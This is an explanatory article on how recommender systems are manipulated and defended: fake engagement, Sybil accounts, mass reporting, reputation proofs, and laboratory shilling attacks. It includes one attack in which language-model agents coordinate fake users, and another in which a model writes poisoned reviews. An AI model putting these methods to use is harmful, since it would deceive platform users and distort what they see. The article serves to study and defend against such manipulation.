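# How deployed recommender systems withstand manipulation

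## How recommender systems rank, and how they are manipulated

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, using signals such as views, likes, follows and purchases. Online shops use them to arrange products, video services to arrange films, and social networks to arrange posts. A ranking signal is any measured behaviour or property that raises or lowers an item's place in the order. Most ranking signals come from the public, and anyone who can open an account can produce some. People who want to promote an item, or demote a rival's, have been faking these signals for more than twenty years. How far they succeed depends on what a platform does with each signal before it next ranks items.

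### From behaviour to ranking

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, as Engadget noted in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X's notes to its May 2026 release (X, 2026) describe the full sequence: gather candidates, predict engagement, rank the candidates, show them, and learn from the response. Other large platforms mostly follow the same sequence, though they differ in detail.

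A recommender system first gathers candidate posts because it cannot score every post for every user. At X, one store supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. A second component searches all other posts. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from authors the user has blocked or muted.

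For each remaining post, a neural network predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of a series of actions. The user might like the post, reply, repost it or follow its author, but might also press "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. The order then follows from a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Further rules adjust the weighted sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, an author's second post in a batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system narrows a few thousand candidate posts to fifty, and 35 reach the feed after a final check for spam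 and rule violations.

Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history that the network uses to make later predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how designers, users and creators also adapt to the effects of a ranking. In one of its cases, US politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

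Platforms set the weights to favour what they want more of. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argued that some platforms maximise predicted engagement, and so favour clicks and likes over stronger signs of long-term value to the user. The institute was concerned with quality, but the choice probably affects security too. An attacker can generate clicks with a script for almost no money but has to spend money to make purchases, so a ranking based on clicks should be cheaper to manipulate than one based on purchases.

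Search engines face similar manipulation. A person who types a query has stated what they want, unlike someone scrolling a feed, but the engine still has to gather candidates and rank them using signals that outsiders can influence, such as the words on a page and the links that point to it. Search spam, meaning pages or links created to obtain a rank that their usefulness would not justify, is the counterpart of fake likes on a video. Search and recommendation can also share technology within a company. In the description of its older code, X listed both Search and the For You timeline among the products that run on one shared set of data and models.

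### How forty accounts can change a ranking

This invented example is simpler than any real system. A platform tries each new video on a small audience and distributes it more widely if at least 20% of viewers engage. It shows one video to 200 people, and only 20 of them (10%) engage, so it does not distribute the video more widely. The video's maker then pays an engagement vendor (a business that sells fake engagement or fake accounts) for forty accounts, which all view the video and engage with it. The platform now counts 60 engagements from 240 viewers, or 25%, and sends the video to a much larger audience, although the real viewers' opinion of it has not changed.

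Forty accounts were more than the maker needed, as 25 would have given 45 out of 225, exactly 20%. In general, if N real viewers engage at rate p and the threshold is t, the number of fully engaging fake accounts needed to reach the threshold is

n = N × (t − p) / (1 − t)

The number of fake accounts needed grows in proportion to the real audience. If 20,000 real people had seen the video and engaged at the same 10% rate, the maker would have needed 2,500 fake accounts. Fake engagement therefore has the most effect early, when few real people have responded.

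Real systems do give new items some kind of early trial. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* interprets X's August 2026 code as allowing one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to rise to around fifteenth place in a feed. An optional mode, off by default, chooses that post by estimating the candidates' like rates. With that mode on, a few early fake likes could plausibly matter much as they do in the example. X's main formula, by contrast, has no single engagement rate for an attacker to push past a threshold. A fake like enters the training data or the history of the account that gave it, and its effect on strangers' feeds is harder for both the attacker and the platform to predict.

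### Routes of attack

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) observe in their survey, *Robust Recommender System*, that attackers can seldom change what real users have done. This leaves them to add new behaviour or alter the items they control.

Researchers have studied fake profiles longer than any other method of manipulation. One attacker creates many identities (Sybil accounts) and gives each a plausible history that also favours the target item. A system that learns which items appeal to the same people then learns a false association between the target and the other items in those histories. Inserting false behaviour into a recommender's training data is called a poisoning attack, or shilling when it uses fake user profiles. The attacker may want to promote an item, demote one, or make recommendations worse in general.

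Fake engagement doesn't require such histories. It consists of likes, views, comments, shares or follows that someone produces to move a ranking or give an impression of popularity, rather than out of interest. The forty accounts in the example used only this method. Where a platform counts disapproval, a group can also block, mute or report a target together, which may lower the target's standing.

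Attackers can also manipulate content rather than users. They can change an item's description or tags so that the system treats it as a more popular item, or build a page around whatever the system ranks highly. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice, since a shop that rewrites a product title to match common searches is doing a mild version of the same thing. The uncivil politicians were also fitting their content to a ranker, and nobody would call that an attack on the software.

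Real people can also manipulate rankings, for pay or for a cause. The Integrity Institute, an organisation that works on the safety of online platforms, lists both bots and real users working together as sources of coordinated inauthentic activity, in which accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The institute argues that such activity is hard to spot because it looks like the virality that platforms hope for, and it raises the engagement, user numbers and revenue by which they judge themselves. A platform that tracks only those totals may mistake manipulation for success.

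### Who attacks, and with what

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. The Integrity Institute groups the motives behind coordination as financial, ideological and personal. Three kinds of attacker correspond roughly to these motives. Their budgets and patience, as given here, are inferred from what they want, not measured.

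Commercial manipulators, who want money, include engagement vendors and their customers, sellers who inflate their own products, and search optimisers who break the rules. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 *New York Times* investigation into the trade in fake YouTube views. Commercial manipulators will spend up to the amount they expect to gain and continue for as long as the business is profitable. An imperfect defence can therefore drive them off by making an attack cost more than it earns.

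State-linked and political operators want to draw attention to a message or change what people believe. Profit does not limit their budgets, and they can maintain accounts for years before using them, although an election may set a deadline. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2021 the *Guardian* reported that Facebook employees had found more than thirty cases of political manipulation involving 25 countries. More recently, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, X took down a network in which 200 accounts had been posting about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the strain on the grid.

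Organised users are the third kind, such as fans who want a favourite to trend or opponents who want someone silenced. They have hardly any money, but they have genuine accounts with years of history, which vendors struggle to supply. Their patience is probably short, because it lasts only as long as the quarrel or the enthusiasm does.

These kinds of attacker overlap in practice, since a government can hire an engagement vendor and a vendor can recruit real people. Any of them may also be an adaptive attacker, who observes the defence and changes method in response.

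### What it means to withstand an attack

Platforms and researchers use the same words for different results. A platform can be said to withstand an attack if it stops the fake accounts, keeps the fake signals out of the ranking, or limits what real users see. The example of the forty accounts shows how these differ.

Suppose first that the platform removes fake accounts. If it removes 16 of the forty before it counts engagements, the remaining 24 bring the video to 44 engagements out of 224, or 19.6%, and the attack narrowly fails. A platform's removal rate is the share of known fake accounts or fake engagement that it has taken down after a stated time. If the platform removes all forty accounts a week later, it can report a removal rate of 100%, but the video has already gone out. Account removal is the oldest and most visible of these defences. DiResta points out that social media companies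 investigated and took down networks of false personas for years before X's latest announcement.

A platform can keep fake signals out of the ranking without removing the accounts that produce them. It gives their engagement little or no weight, so the measured rate stays near 10% and the maker gets nothing for its money. Researchers treat this as a form of fraudster detection, which Zhang and colleagues describe as finding the fraudulent users in the training data and either deleting them or reducing their weight.

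The platform may fail at both and still limit what real users see. Suppose the forty accounts carry the video over the threshold, and the platform shows it to 2,000 more people. If they engage at the same 10% rate as the first audience, a second check can stop the video from spreading further. Its reach, the number of real people who were shown it, is then a couple of thousand rather than a couple of million. Checks after ranking can also limit reach. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, the blogger onyxdigital examined the part of X's August 2026 code that decides whether a reply counts as coordinated spam and whether to attach a safety label that can limit its reach. X also applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, 26 of the checks don't apply when the user follows the author, so X can withhold a post from other users and still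 show it to followers.

The definition of robustness affects how we judge almost any piece of evidence. A platform can have a high removal rate even when manipulation reaches many people, and a network that survives for years may have reached almost nobody. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues define a system as robust if altering its training data, in any way up to a given size, keeps its performance on test data within a set tolerance of the same model trained on clean data. This definition is precise, but it can miss an attack that promotes one item to a great many people, because the attack might hardly change an average over thousands of items. For a deployed system, it is more useful to define robustness as how little an attacker with a given budget can change what the system shows to real users.

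Platforms typically detect manipulation by looking for clusters of accounts that behave like one another and unlike everybody else. The Integrity Institute expects this to work less well over time because attackers have strong incentives and platforms have weak ones. It gives no figures to support this prediction, which concerns the accounts and their signals more than their reach.

Red-teaming and adversarial training, two methods from security and machine learning, are relevant to the manipulation of recommender systems. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission or as a researcher, to find its weaknesses. The attackers report what worked so that the owner can fix it before someone hostile finds the same weakness. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. In recommender research, these attacks are usually small, deliberate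 disturbances added during training, and the standard formula trains the model to minimise the largest error that a disturbance can cause.

### A vulnerability or a design decision

The official record of a flaw in Twitter's recommender system shows how much depends on what counts as an attack. Twitter published its recommendation code at the end of March 2023, and within days the code had an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register of numbered software flaws. According to the entry, CVE-2023-29218, as reproduced by the US standards agency NIST, attackers could reduce an account's reputation score by arranging for many other accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and had done so in March and April 2023. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), gives the publication date as 3 April and the severity as 7.5 out of 10,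 or "high". NIST rated the flaw this severe because the attack needs no special access and no mistake by the victim. It classed all of the harm as loss of availability, a category that normally covers a server that stops responding, although in this case the targeted account lost an audience.

In June 2023 MITRE changed its entry *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), which now has the tag "disputed" and includes the company's reply that letting users unfollow, mute, block and report, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision". The entry gives no number of accounts and no measure of lost reach. Its references are a discussion thread and the code itself, so it reports real-world exploitation without measuring it.

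The company had a point, because the platform invites users to block accounts, and blocks from unconnected users are useful information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on predicted negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets people teach their feeds what they do not want to see. But the people who filed the entry also had a point. If enough accounts can agree to lower a stranger's standing, that stranger's reach depends on who has organised against them, and the company's reply does not address this problem.

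The harm a negative signal can do depends largely on whether it affects only the feed of the person who gave it. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, reports that in the 2023 code, pressing "not interested" cut an author's score to a fifth for that user alone, and the penalty wore off over 140 days. Forty hostile accounts pressing the button would have changed only their own forty feeds. A reputation score attached to the target account is more dangerous because it could lower the target's ranking in everyone's feed.

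X's outline of May 2026 contains no account reputation score, and X stated that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics. Negative signals remain and carry large weights. Social Media Today listed them after the August release: −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block, against 0.5 for a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the report weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report the post, and that the formula subtracts nothing for reports the post has already received. Some readers were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

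That makes a reporting campaign less direct, though not necessarily harmless. With these weights, a predicted 0.1% chance that a viewer will report a post takes 0.234 off its score, as much as a 46.8% chance of a like adds, so a small error in the predicted chance of a report could greatly change a post's rank. Mass reports might cause such errors by entering the training data. They might also trigger moderation outside the formula, which the blog post does not rule out. The published code does not show how often either happens. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that platforms change their weights frequently and that publishing them may help people game the ranking.

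X does treat some coordination as abuse. The reply-spam code that onyxdigital examined is meant to catch accounts that coordinate their replies, even though each reply, like each block, is allowed on its own.

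## What can be proved about resistance to manipulation

Coordinated accounts would be much less of a problem if a platform could be sure that each one belonged to a different person. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur explained why strangers on a network can rarely prove this. He studied networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another with no company in charge. Such networks give the same job to several machines so one hostile machine can do little harm. This protection fails if one party secretly controls all of those machines.

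Two strangers can show that they are two parties only by doing something that one party could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits. An attacker whose computer is 500 times as powerful as the weakest honest participant's can solve 500 puzzles at once and pass as 500 parties. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one and gain an unlimited number of identities. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because if a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker who already has three identities can admit as many more as it likes. The tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and everyone tests everyone else at the same moment. Douceur considered both conditions unrealistic in a large system.

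A trusted authority that certifies identities avoids the problem. A social platform is a kind of authority because it decides who gets an account, but it often knows little more about a new user than an email address or a phone number. Douceur pointed out that a system which identifies computers by their internet addresses implicitly relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and that a change in allocation can undermine it. Similarly, a platform that asks for a phone number relies on the phone companies, so each Sybil account has a small cost, about that of another phone number.

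### Reputation scores

A platform might accept that some accounts are fake and try to give them low reputation scores, calculated from who follows or trusts whom. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that an attacker can exploit any symmetric scoring formula by adding identities. A formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links, so that swapping the accounts' names wouldn't change the scores.

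A network of four people shows why. Ann, Cal and Dee all follow Ben, Ben follows Ann, and nobody follows Cal or Dee. Any sensible formula gives Ben the highest score and Dee a low one. Dee now opens four new accounts and links them in the same way, so that three of them follow a fake Ben, who follows a fake Ann. The two halves of the network are now identical, so a symmetric formula has to give the fake Ben the same score as the real one, and Dee owns an account tied for the highest score. Nobody could copy a network of a billion accounts, but a partial copy can be enough to raise a score.

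Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric formulas resist this trick. These formulas measure reputation from a particular starting point, either by following paths of trust or by treating trust as a flow through pipes of limited width. Suppose Ann trusts Cal up to 3, and Cal trusts Dee up to 1. Any trust that flows from Ann to Dee's fake accounts must pass through the link from Cal to Dee, so no fake can score more than 1 with Ann, however many Dee creates. But a thousand fakes could each score 1, so a platform that adds up votes would also have to limit the total trust passing through that link.

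If a platform keeps one reputation score for each account and computes it only from the pattern of links, the symmetry result implies that fake accounts can raise the score. The platform can break the symmetry by starting from accounts it has verified or from each viewer's own connections, but flows take a lot of computation on a large network. It also has to assume that real users rarely trust fake accounts, and graph-based detection of fake accounts relies on much the same assumption.

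### The influence limiter

A system can also base a rater's reputation on how useful their past ratings were. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarises two of their papers, in which they let anyone rate items but gave new raters almost no influence until their ratings had proved useful. They took the idea partly from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose according to whether they moved the price in the right direction.

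Their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, works separately for each target, meaning a user (or a group of users who all get the same recommendations) for whom the system is making predictions:

1. The system predicts how much the target will like an item.
2. Other users rate the item one after another, and the system records how far each rating moves the prediction.
3. If the target later rates the item, the system works out whether each of those moves made the prediction better or worse. Raters gain credit for improvements and lose it for harm.
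4. On the next item, the system scales down each rater's influence so that the most harm the rater could do is no greater than the credit earned so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

Here n is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will tolerate, measured as the increase in prediction error summed over all items. Each account can do at most c/n of net harm, so n accounts together can do at most c. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. An account gains no credit for a rating that doesn't change the prediction, which makes it hard for thousands of fake accounts to build up credit by agreeing with one another.

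Suppose a platform wants to withstand 10,000 fake accounts and sets c to 1, the harm done by turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. Each account starts with an allowance of 0.0001. Together, the accounts can ruin one prediction for the target or make a hundred predictions worse by 0.01 each. After that, they have no influence unless they earn more.

Honest newcomers start with the same credit of 0.0001, so the platform loses most of the information in their ratings until their credit grows. Suppose an honest user's ratings would cut the error by 0.1 on every item if applied at full strength, and the system applies a fraction of each rating equal to the user's current credit. The credit then grows by 10% with every item and reaches 1, which gives the user full influence, after 97 items. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger attacks. The figures are invented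 and the limiter is simplified.

| Fake accounts withstood (n) | Starting allowance (c = 1) | Honest ratings before full influence | Error reduction lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 49 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 97 | 8.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 145 | 13.5 |

Preparing for a hundred times as many fake accounts requires only 48 more ratings from each honest user. This agrees with Resnick and Sami's 2007 proof that the information the limiter discards from each honest user grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c.

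In their 2008 paper, they proved that no design can avoid this loss. Any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information from each genuine rater in proportion to the same logarithm. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 10,000 fake accounts toss a coin to call each item good or bad, about ten of them will have a perfect record after ten items, and about one will after thirteen. Until then, the system can't tell an expert from a lucky guesser, so it has to limit the influence of both. Each doubling of the number of guessers adds roughly one item to this wait.

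Resnick and Sami concluded that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake (Sybil) accounts. To do so, a system would have to wait forever, and so ignore everyone. They sought protection that did not depend on how many raters were honest, so their result does not cover designs that make further assumptions, for example about who trusts whom.

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* showed that nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend what the most similar users liked, are highly susceptible to manipulation. These methods were common in commercial systems at the time, and the paper introduced alternatives that are relatively robust. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, extended his earlier results to users who deal with one another and may get different payoffs from the same exchange. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023),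 in *PORE*, wanted provable robustness to poisoning because they expected attackers and defenders to keep countering each other's latest methods indefinitely without it.

### Where the assumptions fail

On a real platform, the influence limiter would have too little evidence, because it can measure whether a rater was helpful only when the target later rates the same item. In the simplified example, a rater and a target need 97 items in common, but most pairs of strangers on a video service probably have very few in common. Pooling users into groups would help, but only if everyone in a group got the same recommendations, so recommendations would no longer be personalized to each user. Resnick and Sami left open how to combine evidence from several targets safely.

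The limiter also counts only the immediate change in a prediction. An attacker might give a rating that does no harm by itself but misleads the system about later items. Resnick and Sami considered this a greater danger in recommenders than in markets, because recommenders typically use well-known algorithms and an attacker can work out a rating's effect in advance.

For a platform with political or commercial attackers, the most serious weakness of the guarantee is probably that it limits only net damage. An account can earn credit with 97 helpful ratings and then use all of it on one false rating. The guarantee still holds, because the help was worth at least as much as the harm. But the attacker may care only about the last item, especially if it is a video about a candidate on the day before an election. Resnick and Sami chose this measure deliberately, because a fixed cap on the damage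 to any single item would have meant ignoring more information from honest raters.

The bound also applies to each target separately. A total error of 1 is trivial for one user but significant if an attacker can cause it for each of fifty million users. The platform has to choose n, the number of fake accounts it prepares for, in advance. If it prepares for 10,000 and 50,000 arrive, the limit on damage is five times as high.

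### When an attack pays

Resnick and Sami made limiting damage their main aim because attackers who can do little damage have no incentive to attack. Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on its price. An attacker who wants to make money should go ahead only if

V > n × p / s

where V is the expected value of the reach gained, n is the number of working accounts the attack needs, p is the price of an account, and s is the share of accounts that survive long enough to affect the ranking. The attacker has to buy n/s accounts in order to end up with n.

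Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs 10,000 working accounts at $0.10 each and that the reach is worth $3,000 to the attacker. If the platform removes 20% of the accounts in time, the attacker has to buy 12,500 for $1,250. Doubling the removal rate to 40% raises the cost to about $1,670, which still leaves a profit, but doubling it again to 80% raises the cost to $5,000, and the attack loses money. The attacker breaks even at a removal rate of two-thirds.

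Doubling a removal rate r multiplies the attacker's cost by (1 − r)/(1 − 2r), as long as r is below one half. Going from 10% to 20% raises the cost by only 12.5%, while going from 40% to 80% triples it. Small improvements matter a lot when the removal rate is already high, since going from 98% to 99% halves the number of survivors and so doubles the cost.

Only timely removals count towards this. Later ones leave s at 1, so the attacker pays the lowest possible price. Surviving accounts that the attacker can reuse make the next attack cheaper. The same inequality applies to an influence limiter, which removes no accounts but raises n by making each one less effective, or raises p by making the attacker pay for a history of useful ratings.

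The condition best describes engagement vendors and their customers, and researchers have measured real prices and removal rates by buying from these vendors. It applies less well to governments, which need not make a profit, and to fans, who already have accounts. A removal rate high enough to put a vendor out of business might not deter either group.

### A guarantee that depends on "Not Interested"

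Some newer recommenders, not yet widely adopted, use clicks on a "Not Interested" button to provide a mathematical guarantee about what users will see. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) studied how a coordinated group could affect such a system in *With a Little Help From My Friends*.

The platform first sets a limit, for example that users would flag on average no more than 2% of the items in a list as "Not Interested". A model estimates the risk of a flag for every user and item. The recommender drops items whose risk is above a cutoff and often replaces them with videos that the user has already watched without flagging. To choose the cutoff, the platform uses a calibration set, which consists of records from users it kept out of training. It picks the most lenient cutoff that would have kept the average for these users within the limit, with a small margin for the size of the sample.

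Conformal risk control guarantees that future users will, on average, see no more unwanted items than a set limit. The guarantee holds even if the risk model is poor, because a poor model leads to a stricter cutoff. It requires the calibration users and the future users to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee covers only the average, so an individual user may see more unwanted items.

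De Toni and colleagues proved that false flags from a hostile group make this guarantee stricter rather than breaking it. If 1% of the calibration users flag everything they see, a limit of 2% for the whole population becomes a limit of about 1% for honest users, because the hostile group has used up half of the allowance. But false flags violate the practical assumption that people flag only what they dislike, so the system throws out good recommendations in response to dislike that doesn't exist.

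A small group can have a large effect because honest users rarely flag videos. In data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform, the average user flagged about 0.002% of videos. At that rate, 40 people who each flag 1% of what they see produce about five times as many flags as 4,000 ordinary users.

De Toni and colleagues simulated such groups with the Kuaishou data and an existing recommendation model. A group of about forty users, or 1% of the calibration set, lowered the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20% while flagging at most 1% of the items they saw. The researchers measured quality with nDCG, which is higher when the items a user wants are nearer the top of the list. Their formula subtracts one score from the other, so the 20% seems to be a fall of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A group a fifth of that size, whose members flagged 10% of items, lowered nDCG by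 about 10% and recall, the share of wanted items that reach the top twenty, by about 60%. Under the strongest attack, up to 80% of the recommended videos were ones the user had already seen.

These worst cases require inside knowledge, because the group has to flag the items that the platform's model scores as least risky. Outsiders can't see those scores but might be able to approximate them, the researchers note. When the simulated groups chose items by likes, list position or subject instead, they had little effect until their members flagged around a tenth of everything they saw. That is about 5,000 times the average rate, and a platform should be able to notice it. When the smaller group targeted the most-liked videos, it lowered nDCG by about 2% instead of 10%.

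The attackers could not choose what to suppress, either. Flagging every video in one category reduced that category's exposure no more than flagging the same number of videos at random, because the system counts flags regardless of which videos received them. An attacker who wants to suppress a rival's videos therefore gains almost nothing, and V in the break-even condition is close to zero for anyone except a vandal or a competitor of the whole platform. But the researchers kept the recommendation model fixed and recalculated only the cutoff. If a platform also retrains its models on the flags, a campaign against one category might well lead the system to recommend that category less.

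The proposed remedy is to give each user a separate cutoff, calculated only from that user's history, so that hostile users can spoil only their own feeds. Against the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4 compared with a shared cutoff, and it removed about 99% of the repeated videos. It also keeps a few people who flag a lot in good faith from making the feed more cautious for everyone.

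Setting a separate cutoff for each user requires a lot of history from that user. The safety margin in the formula is 1/(Q + 1), where Q is the number of recorded interactions, and it can't be larger than the limit. A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 interactions from a user who has never flagged anything, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. For newcomers, De Toni and colleagues suggest a preset cutoff, or one borrowed from users who are connected to the newcomer or behave similarly. Borrowing would again let other people's flags, possibly including flags from fake accounts, affect the newcomer's feed.

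## Laboratory attacks and adversarial training

A proof limits what any attacker could do to a simplified system. To find out what one attack does to one recommender, researchers usually run a simulation on public data, such as the film ratings that the University of Minnesota publishes as MovieLens. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Train a recommender on the real data, choose a target item, and measure its exposure, meaning the share of real users who have it in their top ten.
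2. Generate fake profiles, often 1% as many as there are real users, each about as active as the average real user.
3. Add the fake profiles to the data and train the recommender again.
4. Measure the target's exposure to real users again.

Researchers report exposure as the "hit ratio". Many studies also run a detector on the mixed data to see how many fake profiles it finds.

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) set the pattern for later laboratory attacks. Its fake users rated the target film highly and hid that rating among ratings of other films. Those other ratings were near the average for all films or, if the attacker knew more, near each film's own average. Recommenders based on similar items were harder to manipulate than those based on similar users. The attacks barely changed the usual measures of accuracy. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues,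 2025) reports much the same result for newer attacks, with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones lowering the average quality of recommendations by about 1% or less on film and news data.

### The attacker's problem

Lam and Riedl's fake users followed fixed recipes. Later researchers treated the choice of profiles as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose F to maximise A(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ; R + F)

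Here R is the real data, F is the set of fake profiles, and θ stands for the recommender's parameters. The platform trains on both real and fake data and chooses the θ with the lowest prediction error, L. The attacker looks for the F that gives the target the most exposure, A, after this training.

Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because every change to the fake profiles changes the outcome of the training. An outsider also can't retrain the platform's system. In most studies, the attacker therefore builds a substitute recommender from whatever data is available and computes a gradient, which shows how small changes to the profiles would affect the target's rank in the substitute. The attacker makes the most useful changes, repeats the process, and then uses the finished profiles against the real system. This works only if the two systems respond to the profiles similarly.

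### Four recent attacks

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generated fake profiles with a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible user history remains. The target item and a real user who liked it guide each step, and a penalty discourages the fake users from resembling one another. On a MovieLens dataset with 6,038 users, about 60 fake profiles raised the targets' exposure from 0.04% to 0.83%, measured in a list of fifty items rather than ten. On a smaller MovieLens dataset with the same recommender, the attack raised exposure from 0.57% to 2.06%, while profiles filled in at random, much as in 2004, raised it to 1.80%.

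An attacker who struggles to interest a group of readers in an obscure book can promote it indirectly, by also promoting a second book closer to their tastes. If the fake users interact with both books, the recommender learns to associate them, and the obscure book benefits from the other's success. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IndirectAD* because sceptics had argued that poisoning needs fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. With ten fake accounts in a dataset of 21,965 Amazon book buyers, they got a book into the top twenty recommendations for 1.14% of a group with similar tastes, up from zero. A direct attack with the same number of accounts left it at zero.

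The target group was one of ten, so if it was of average size, 1.14% means the book reached about 25 readers at most. For a randomly chosen group, the share fell to 0.40%. Mao and colleagues also tried the attack on a MovieLens dataset with a single fake account, and exposure on one recommender rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. That rise may be chance, because their two measurements without any attack, 5.36% and 5.82%, differ by more.

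Some recommenders learn from the text of reviews as well as ratings, so Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, had a language model write a review to go with each fake rating. They used three small datasets and added fake users equal to 3% of the real ones. In recommenders that use reviews, the target item's exposure in the top ten rose from zero to between 26% and 74%. The highest figures came from a recommender whose inner workings the attacker knew. In recommenders that use only ratings, exposure after the attack was between 13% and 63%.

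The fourth attack adapts as it proceeds. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (September 2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues used language-model agents to control a group of fake users. In each round, a coordinating agent assigns some accounts to explore, some to behave like ordinary users, some to promote the target and some to rest. It judges progress from the recommendations the accounts receive, and it slows down or changes the roles when the accounts seem to be having no effect on the system. The attack needs no training and took about 24 minutes to bring a target into the top ten.

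On a small MovieLens dataset, the coordinated attack raised exposure in the top ten from 0.18% to 4.0%, nearly three times the closest rival's result. In another comparison, where all three agent-based attacks ran on the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, its lead shrank to about 18%, so it is unclear how much the coordination itself contributes.

The table gives one result from each study.

| Study | Fake users | Length of list | Exposure before attack | Exposure after attack |
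|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues, films | 1% | 50 | 0.04% | 0.83% |
| Mao and colleagues, books | 0.1% | 20 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Yang and colleagues, musical instruments | 3% | 10 | 0% | 56% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, films | 0.5–3% | 10 | 0.18% | 4.0% |

Readers can't tell from the table which attack is best, because the results depend more on the test conditions than on the attack. Yang and colleagues also tried random profiles on their musical-instrument data, with a recommender that used only ratings, and reached an exposure of 26%, but random profiles reached 0.41% in Nguyen and colleagues' film data. The musical-instrument data has only 1,429 users and 900 items, with about seven reviews per user, so a few dozen fake users can greatly change what a recommender learns.

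### Fake users who look too normal

Nguyen and colleagues tested their attack against five detectors published between 2007 and 2023. The detectors found 26% to 35% of its fake accounts, compared with 57% to 92% of those from three earlier attacks. Mao and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but an established detector scored no higher than 0.22 against indirect promotion.

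These figures are so low that they suggest the fake users were recognisable after all. An AUC of 0.22 means the detector usually rated fake users as less suspicious than real people. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.78, a fairly good score. The five detectors in the agent study classified only 33% to 40% of accounts correctly, so reversing every classification would have made them correct 60% to 67% of the time.

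Measurements by Qiao and colleagues suggest an explanation. Their fake users scored 1.13 on a standard measure of distance from the average user, while real users scored 1.63. The fake users also varied much less than real people do. A detector that looks for unusual accounts will miss fake users who are too typical. A platform could also look for accounts that are too typical, but it would then flag many real people with ordinary tastes, and an attacker could adapt by making the fake users somewhat more eccentric.

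Attackers already accept a weaker effect to avoid detection. In one test by Mao and colleagues, every fake user interacted with both the target and the go-between item, and exposure reached 0.74%. A simple detector of unusual item pairs had an AUC of 0.72. When only 30% of the fake users linked the two items, the AUC fell to 0.61, but exposure also fell, to 0.40%.

### Adversarial training

Xiangnan He and colleagues introduced the best-known form of adversarial training for recommenders in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (2018). It builds on a common type of recommender that stores a list of numbers for each user and each item and combines the two lists into a score. Ordinary training takes an item i that user u chose and an item j that the user didn't choose, and adjusts the numbers so that i scores higher. The error to minimise is

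L(Θ) = −Σ ln σ(score of i for u − score of j for u)

where Θ stands for all the stored numbers and σ converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The error is small when the chosen items score well above the others. A further term, left out here, keeps the stored numbers from growing too large.

Adversarial training adds an imaginary opponent who can alter the stored numbers slightly:

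min over Θ, max over Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(Θ) + λ L(Θ + Δ)

The opponent chooses the disturbance Δ, no larger than ε, that makes the error as large as possible. Training then adjusts Θ to keep the error low both with and without the disturbance, and λ sets how much the disturbed case counts. In practice, each round uses a gradient to find the direction in which the error rises fastest, moves the numbers a distance ε that way, and then updates the model.

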